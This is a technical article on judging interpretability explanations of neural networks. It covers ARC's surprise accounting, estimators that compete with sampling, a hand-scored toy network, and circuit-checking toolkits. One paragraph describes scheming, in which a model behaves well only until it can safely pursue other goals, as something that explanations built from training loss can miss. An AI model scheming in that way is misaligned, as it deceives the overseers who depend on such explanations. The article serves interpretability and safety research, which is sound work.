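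Circuit researchers often reason this way already. In ARC's example, one neuron in an image network detects curves using the output of an earlier curve detector. This explanation would fail if another neuron cancelled the earlier detector's signal. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless they find one, whereas a proof would have to rule it out.

ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are, but unlike those bounds, they could be too high.

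### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. ARC's score is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding two terms, and a lower total is better. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, which comes from everything in it that could have turned out differently but happened to work out. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

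ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit passes all eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. Some wires also have a NOT gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. It could equally have been an AND gate, so this observation adds 1 bit to the total. Each TRUE output now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

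The next pattern involves the NOT gates. Each of the eight inputs passes through a NOT gate in exactly one half of the circuit. At the other seven pairs of matching wires, either both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. The pattern adds 15 bits, one for each pair. If the AND and OR gates are independent, it makes the two halves slightly more likely to have different outputs. The correlation between the halves is −1 at the inputs and halves with each layer, to −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 78%.

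The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. It adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Together with the NOT gates, it makes one half the exact negation of the other. "A or not A" is always true, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
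| The same, with the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, with the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The post's author built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its negation, so there was no further structure to find unless some arose by chance. For other systems, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random circuits is 10 bits of optimisation. If the total surprise matches the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

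### What the bits count

A reader of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, and ARC replied that the basic idea is the same but the problem is different. The shortest description of the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which takes only a few bits in a two-part code. That description gives a simpler circuit with the same outputs, while surprise accounting scores explanations of why this particular circuit produces them.

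Proof length counts every step of an argument, including steps that would work for any network. Those steps add no surprise, because they couldn't have turned out differently. Surprise accounting also gives credit to explanations that prove nothing. For example, knowing that the final gate is an OR gate doesn't rule out an output of FALSE on any input, but it removes more than half of the surprise.

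Checking all 256 inputs proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but it is a poor explanation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe each step of such a proof as working out "by coincidence". The proof doesn't explain why all 256 checks succeeded, so the total surprise is still 256 bits. Similarly, ARC considers a lookup table of a network's answers good enough only if no other explanation has a lower total, as may be the case for memorised facts.

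Surprise in this sense differs slightly from the usual quantity in information theory. The circuit has 15 gates with two inputs each, so 45 bits specify it completely by giving the type of each gate and whether each gate input has a NOT. Someone who knew those bits and could calculate without limit would find none of the outputs surprising. Exhaustive checking still counts as 256 bits of surprise because the person doing it couldn't predict the results. The score therefore depends on a judgement about which results someone could have expected, and ARC has no general formula for that.

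### How a low total can mislead

The explanation based on NOT gates gives an estimate that 78% of outputs are TRUE, but the true figure is 100%. The estimate is wrong because it relies on the AND and OR gates being independent. The remaining 91 bits of surprise are a clear sign that the explanation is missing something. There would be no such sign if the omitted parts happened to cancel, as they can in a circuit with a perfect recovery score.

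The total can also be a poor guide for a researcher who is still looking for an explanation. The pattern of NOT gates accounts for 15 of the 23 bits in the complete explanation, yet finding it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits. By ARC's method, noticing only the eight NOT gates at the inputs adds 8 bits and saves none, because without the rest of the pattern the two halves have no predictable correlation at the final gate. ARC hoped to find explanations of real networks automatically by using gradient descent to minimise total surprise, but such a search could easily stop at the OR gate.

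The number of bits also depends on which other circuits are considered possible. A reader asked why the OR gate counts for only 1 bit. ARC replied that it had imagined drawing the circuit from a "reference class" in which every gate is equally likely to be AND or OR and every wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. If there were four equally likely kinds of gate, each of the eight observations about gates would take 2 bits, and the complete explanation would total 31 bits instead of 23. ARC called its choice somewhat arbitrary and said the underlying problem was unresolved.

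Rare inputs are a problem for surprise accounting, as they are for description length, because an explanation of average behaviour can omit a rare danger and still score almost as well. ARC initially answered that a good explanation of common behaviour may cover the rare cases too. For instance, the best explanation of why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs is probably still the 23-bit one, which shows that it outputs TRUE on all of them. But this works only if the same structure is responsible for both the common and the rare behaviour. ARC also suggested adjusting an explanation to focus on rare events, and said that it was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for such events.

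The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, includes a stronger form of this objection. An explanation would have to cover scheming, in which a model behaves well only until it can safely pursue other goals, even though scheming doesn't affect performance in training. It would also have to ignore many other details that don't affect performance. Minimising the surprise of the training loss gives no reason to include scheming and omit those other details.

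### Forty bits for ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small trained networks, includes a surprise account of a network with ten weights. The network takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, that is, the smaller. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

The difference between the network's two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network is right as long as a specific coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions include inputs that are nearly equal, so the coefficients there have to be nearly equal too.

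ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them were greater than 1 in absolute value. Checking which coefficient was larger in the four easy regions added 4 bits. In the other two regions, the coefficients matched to within about one part in 2¹¹, which added 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over, because the near-match also predicts the error rate of about one in 13,000.

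ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, since 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that training applied. It didn't measure that optimisation separately. Its main argument is that training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, which accounts for 22 of the 40 bits. The count also depends on a reference class, because it assumes that a weight has an even chance of being larger than 1. If only one weight in ten were that large, the four size checks would contribute about 7 bits instead of 4.

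This analysis checks the regions almost one by one, which wouldn't work for a deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. For a network with 32 weights that finds the second-largest of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure.

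The method failed on a network with 432 weights, which uses 16 neurons to find the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons compute, including the largest number so far with one position left out. When that position holds the largest number, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own network. It also had no explanation of how the approximation errors build up. ARC considers its account of the network incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, though a researcher might reasonably call it a partial circuit explanation.

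### Competing with sampling

*AlgZoo* keeps surprise accounting as the test of full understanding, but says that ARC is now less focused on it. In practice, ARC measures how close an estimate comes to the true value for a given amount of compute. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) explain the change in *Competing with sampling*, writing that ARC previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging whether its methods were good enough.

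The new benchmark is random sampling. Averaging a network's output over N random inputs estimates its expected output with a mean squared error of the output's variance divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can always be at least as accurate with the same compute. The explanation must not be much longer than the list of the network's weights.

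"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but it means that the estimate is derived from the network's structure rather than from examples. Suppose an explanation predicts that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs someone checks. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has derived from the network's structure implies that the other inputs behave the same way.

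An explanation could score well on this benchmark by simply stating the answer. Surprise accounting would not reward this, because the stated answer is as surprising as the behaviour itself. Squared error does not count the surprise of the explanation, so Neyman and colleagues require the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The clearest success so far is on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track means, covariances and only some of the higher-order relationships between neurons. With 256 neurons per layer, their best methods were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight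 layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

An experiment by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues shows how the presumption of independence can fail. Relationships between different neurons become weaker as a random network gets wider, so the higher-order ones are safe to ignore. Terms in which the same neuron appears more than once can't be ignored in this way. When they removed the corrections for those terms, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method no longer kept up with sampling in wide networks.

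The method did especially well on rare events. With roughly the compute needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated to within 30% the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, even when that probability was about one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event. This addresses the problem of rare inputs more directly than a low surprise total for average behaviour does.

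However, random weights are the most favourable case for presuming independence. The method has no good guarantees for trained networks, because training can create the kind of higher-order structure that the method ignores. Neyman and colleagues had made only partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only one of which was trained. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, reported that on small trained language models with one to four layers, methods using the model's internals were better than simple sampling at estimating the probabilities of rare events, but worse than the best methods that don't use the internals. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the network with 432 weights.

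ARC's plan in 2026 is to detect structure as training adds it to a network and pass that structure to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano writes that he thinks good explanations very likely exist for all computational behaviour. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding them is about as easy as training the network.

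## One small network scored by all four metrics

This section compares the four metrics on one explanation of a made-up network that is simple enough to score by hand. The network sorts inputs into two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Its output is the logit for +1 minus the logit for −1, so it predicts +1 whenever the output is positive.

The output is the sum of two components, A and B. A is 3y, where y is the correct label, so A alone would always give the right answer. B is −6 on inputs that have a feature f and 0 on all others. A random fifth of inputs have f, regardless of their label.

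| Correct label | Has f | Share of inputs | A | B | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | No | 40% | 3 | 0 | 3 | Right |
| +1 | Yes | 10% | 3 | −6 | −3 | Wrong |
| −1 | No | 40% | −3 | 0 | −3 | Right |
| −1 | Yes | 10% | −3 | −6 | −9 | Right |

The network is right on 90% of inputs. The explanation to be scored is that only A matters. This is false because B causes all of the network's errors.

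### Loss and logit difference

The logit difference, right answer minus wrong answer, is y times the output. In the order of the table, it is 3, −3, 3 and 9, which gives an average of

$$0.8 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 9 = 3.0$$

An input with logit difference d has a cross-entropy loss of ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ). That is 0.0486 for a difference of 3, 3.0486 for −3 and 0.0001 for 9, so the average loss is

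$$0.8 \times 0.0486 + 0.1 \times 3.0486 + 0.1 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.344$$

For the shuffled baseline, each output is paired with a label of +1 half the time and −1 half the time. The average loss is then 1.549 for an output of 3 or −3, and 4.500 for an output of −9. The baseline loss is 0.9 × 1.549 + 0.1 × 4.500 ≈ 1.844.

If only A matters, B's value can be replaced with its value on any other input. After this resampling, B is still −6 on a fifth of the inputs with each label, although on different inputs, so the logit differences have the same distribution as before. The loss stays at 0.344 and the average logit difference at 3.0, so the explanation recovers 100% of both.

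The network makes an error only when the label is +1 and B is −6. On those inputs, the resampled B is −6 a fifth of the time, so the circuit reproduces only a fifth of the errors. The circuit also makes new errors on a fifth of the +1 inputs that the network gets right. These new errors cancel out the missing ones, as described earlier.

Mean ablation instead sets B to its average, −1.2. The output is then 1.8 for one label and −4.2 for the other, and the logit differences of 1.8 and 4.2 again average 3.0. The loss falls to (0.153 + 0.015)/2 ≈ 0.084, which gives a recovery of

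$$\frac{1.844 - 0.084}{1.844 - 0.344} \approx 117\%$$

The circuit is now always right, so it reproduces none of the network's errors. How far loss recovered exceeds 100% depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the network with both components mean-ablated, which outputs −1.2 on every input and has a loss of 0.863, the same circuit recovers 150%.

| | B resampled | B set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
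| Loss recovered, from shuffled labels | 100% | 117% |
| Logit difference recovered | 100% | 100% |
| Recovered by KL divergence | 71% | 66% |
| Correct agreement | 91% | 100% |
| Error agreement | 20% | 0% |

For the KL row, the zero point comes from ablating both components in the same way. KL divergence detects the missing mechanism because a divergence on one input can't offset a divergence on another.

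Even these checks can fail if the replacement inputs are too similar to the originals. Researchers often choose pairs of prompts that differ only in the correct answer. In this example, both members of such a pair would have f or both would lack it, so resampling wouldn't change B. The circuit would match all of the network's outputs exactly, including its errors, but f would still be unexplained. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

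### Description length

Suppose that a receiver knows the inputs and the value of A on each, and needs the network's answers. When the label is −1, the network always answers −1, so no corrections are necessary. When the label is +1, a fifth of the answers differ from what A predicts, and listing these exceptions takes H(0.2) ≈ 0.722 bits per input. Averaged over both labels, the cost of leaving out f is

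$$0.5 \times 0.722 \approx 0.361 \text{ bits per input}$$

Without an explanation, the answers would take 0.971 bits each, because 40% of them are +1. Knowing A therefore removes 63% of the bits. The explanation is substantial but incomplete when measured by description length, although it is complete by the recovery scores.

Whether the explanation should include f depends on the number of inputs. In a two-part code, describing f and its effect shortens the total code only if the description takes fewer than 36 bits for 100 inputs, or 3,610 bits for 10,000. A 500-bit description would shorten it only for more than about 1,400 inputs.

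If f occurred on one input in 1,000, omitting it would add only about 57 bits over 10,000 inputs. The number of added bits also depends on which behaviour is being explained. If the receiver needs the exact outputs instead of the answers, f also affects the −1 inputs, where the output is either −3 or −9, and the number of bits added by omitting it doubles to 0.722 per input.

Surprise accounting would leave the same 0.361 bits of surprise per input if the explanation treated the exceptions as a random fifth of the +1 inputs. The explanation's own surprise would depend on the weights that produce A and B, which the example doesn't specify.

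### Proof bounds

The accuracy that a proof can certify for this network depends on what it uses about B, in addition to the fact that A is 3y:

| What the proof uses about B | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| B is at most 6 in size | 0% |
| B is also never positive | 50% |
| B is −6 on a fifth of inputs and 0 elsewhere | 80% |
| B is −6 exactly when f is present, and f is unrelated to the label | 90% |

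If the proof uses only the fact that B lies between −6 and 6, B could oppose A on every input and reverse every answer. If the proof also uses the fact that B is never positive, it guarantees that the network classifies every −1 input correctly, because B can only push those outputs further in the right direction. If it also uses how often B is −6, but not on which inputs, it must still allow for all of those inputs having the label +1. To establish the network's actual accuracy, the proof must use how f relates to the label.

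So the explanation that scored 100% on loss and logit difference certifies nothing without further facts about B. The proof is this strict only because B is large enough to change an answer. If B were at most 2 in size, it could never outweigh A, and A alone would certify 100% accuracy, even with f unexplained.

Suppose B is −2 when f is present. The network is then always right, but when the correct answer is +1, f lowers the probability the network assigns to it from 95% to 73%. Resampling B still recovers 100% of the loss and the logit difference. Listing the answers takes no corrections, and error agreement is undefined because there are no errors. Of the measures in this example, only those that compare complete outputs, such as KL divergence or a description length for exact outputs, would show that something is missing.

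### Which poor explanations pass

| Metric | What it rewards | A poor explanation it accepts | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of loss recovered | An average loss as low as the network's | "Only A matters", whose errors fall on the wrong inputs | KL divergence from the network on each input, with replacement inputs that vary f |
| Logit difference recovered | The same average preference for the right answer over a wrong one | A circuit that always picks the right name where the network sometimes picks the wrong one | Error agreement |
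| Description length | Few bits for the explanation and its corrections together | One that omits a rare mechanism because describing it takes more bits than it saves | Tests on inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour |
| Proof bound | High certified accuracy for little computation | One that omits any effect too small to change an answer | A bound on the output or the loss instead of accuracy |

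No single row's check is enough for the whole table. For instance, error agreement can't detect an effect that never changes an answer, and a bound on the loss may be too loose to be useful.

### Toolkits that combine several checks

Some researchers now report several checks side by side. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe, searches for circuits and applies six checks to the result:

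- Patching: how much of the logit difference remains when everything outside the circuit moves towards its activations on an altered prompt.
- Ablation: how much remains when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit.
- Stability: how similar the circuits are when the search uses different samples of prompts.
- Robustness: whether the patching score holds for reworded prompts and other alterations.
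- Baseline comparison: whether the circuit beats circuits of the same size made of random components or those with the largest weights.
- Generalisation: whether the circuit also works on a related task.

An optional seventh check repeats the search and measures how consistently a circuit-based change to the model has the intended effect. None of the seven checks counts bits, proves a bound or compares the circuit's errors with the model's.

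The explanation "only A matters" would probably pass all six main checks. It recovers 100% of the logit difference under both patching and ablation. B lowers the logit difference on +1 inputs and raises it by the same amount on −1 inputs, so a search that ranks components by average effect should always choose A. The only other circuit of the same size, B alone, has an average logit difference of 0. Rewording the prompts changes nothing if f remains equally common and unrelated to the label.

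Testing the explanation on a related task could reveal its flaw, but only if f is linked to the label in that task. If the same share of inputs had f, but every input with f had the label +1, the network's average logit difference would fall to 1.8 while the circuit's stayed at 3.0, a recovery of 167%.

Reporting the checks separately is still useful because they often disagree. Seth and colleagues ran one search method on two tasks in each of six models. Patching scores were at least 0.91 in all twelve cases, but ablation scores, with zeros as the replacement, ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. In another test, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the model's tendency to refuse when scored by patching, but favoured compliance under zero ablation.

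The checks also need their own baselines. The indirect object circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had a perfect patching score, but it kept 371 of the model's 528 components. Its stability score was 0.83, meaning that on average 83% of the components selected by either of two search runs were selected by both. For two random selections of that size, the figure would be about 54%.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, a search method called CD-T produced a circuit that scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation. Its top 15 components included none of the 15 attention heads that Seth and colleagues took from the published circuit. They cite this as a reason to compare components as well as scores. But 12 of the top 15 components were MLP blocks, which the model needs for the task and the published list of heads doesn't cover, so the lack of overlap counts less against the circuit than it seems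 to.

### Has anyone validated the combination?

The seven studies that accompany CircuitKIT test the parts of the library separately. None tests whether a circuit that passes all six checks is more likely to be correct than one that passes two or three.

Three of the studies test whether circuits are useful for changing a model. In the first, Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the components of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using ten methods to decide which ones to keep. Methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy on yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of −0.78). When they used the scores to decide which components to store at higher precision, patching scores had no significant relationship with accuracy, while ablation scores had a positive one (0.73). In fine-tuning, updating the highest-ranked components worked no better on average than updating a random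 selection of the same size.

The team cautions that the pruning correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed. Usefulness for pruning also differs from correctness, because a component may be essential to the model in general but irrelevant to the behaviour that a circuit explains. The results show that one check can't replace another, but they don't show how to combine them.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a single program to find circuits for many tasks in GPT-2 small, and uses a smaller set of checks. Besides a score based on KL divergence, it has three: removing the circuit must destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size must fail, and the circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers identified. The circuits for seven new tasks all passed the first two checks. The circuits for the six tasks with known components contained 42 of those 44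 components.

These circuits contained between 1.5% and 4% of the model's edges. A random selection that small would rarely connect the input to the output usefully, so it is easy to beat. The comparison with known components is more informative, but it isn't available for behaviours that nobody has explained yet. Because every circuit passed, the results don't show whether the checks would reject one that was plausible but wrong. In the made-up network, A passes the removal and random-circuit checks, although its KL score of 71% would be a warning.

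Geng and colleagues come closest to testing a combination of scores, using the pairs of equally large circuits described earlier. They scored each circuit by KL divergence, logit difference and a probability-based measure. On the four tasks in pretrained models, all three measures gave a better score to the circuit that did worse on new prompts under resampling in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). In 144 of those, it did worse by at least five percentage points. Some of the other comparisons produced ties or disagreement, so when all three measures agreed, they were wrong at least 8.5% of the time.

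KL divergence alone ranked the worse circuit higher in 18% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the ablation. Requiring all three scores to agree therefore avoids many mistakes, though partly by leaving some pairs unranked. It can't remove errors the scores share, and they share many because they come from the same runs with the same replacement activations. Adding a check that uses different replacements, or none, should help more than adding another formula for scoring the same runs.

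Other proposals concern what researchers should report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist for claims about minimal circuits that counts missing evidence as a failure. Its worked example has evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary, but fails because nobody checked whether changing the random seed or the way ties are broken during the search would give a different circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a common framework with five dimensions of evaluation. *Position* (2026) lists the assumptions that common metrics leave untested, and calls reporting those metrics "necessary but not sufficient" for causal claims. A checklist can show that a test is missing, but not how often a wrong explanation would pass every test listed.

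Measuring that would require networks with known mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar check on the tests behind their claim that different copying circuits perform the same computation. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests correctly detected the difference. Without this control, the failure to find different copying mechanisms could have meant that the tests were too weak.

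A comparable trial of CircuitKIT's six checks could use the models in InterpBench, whose circuits are known. It would need to include wrong explanations that are hard to catch, especially ones that omit a component like B, whose effects average out to zero.
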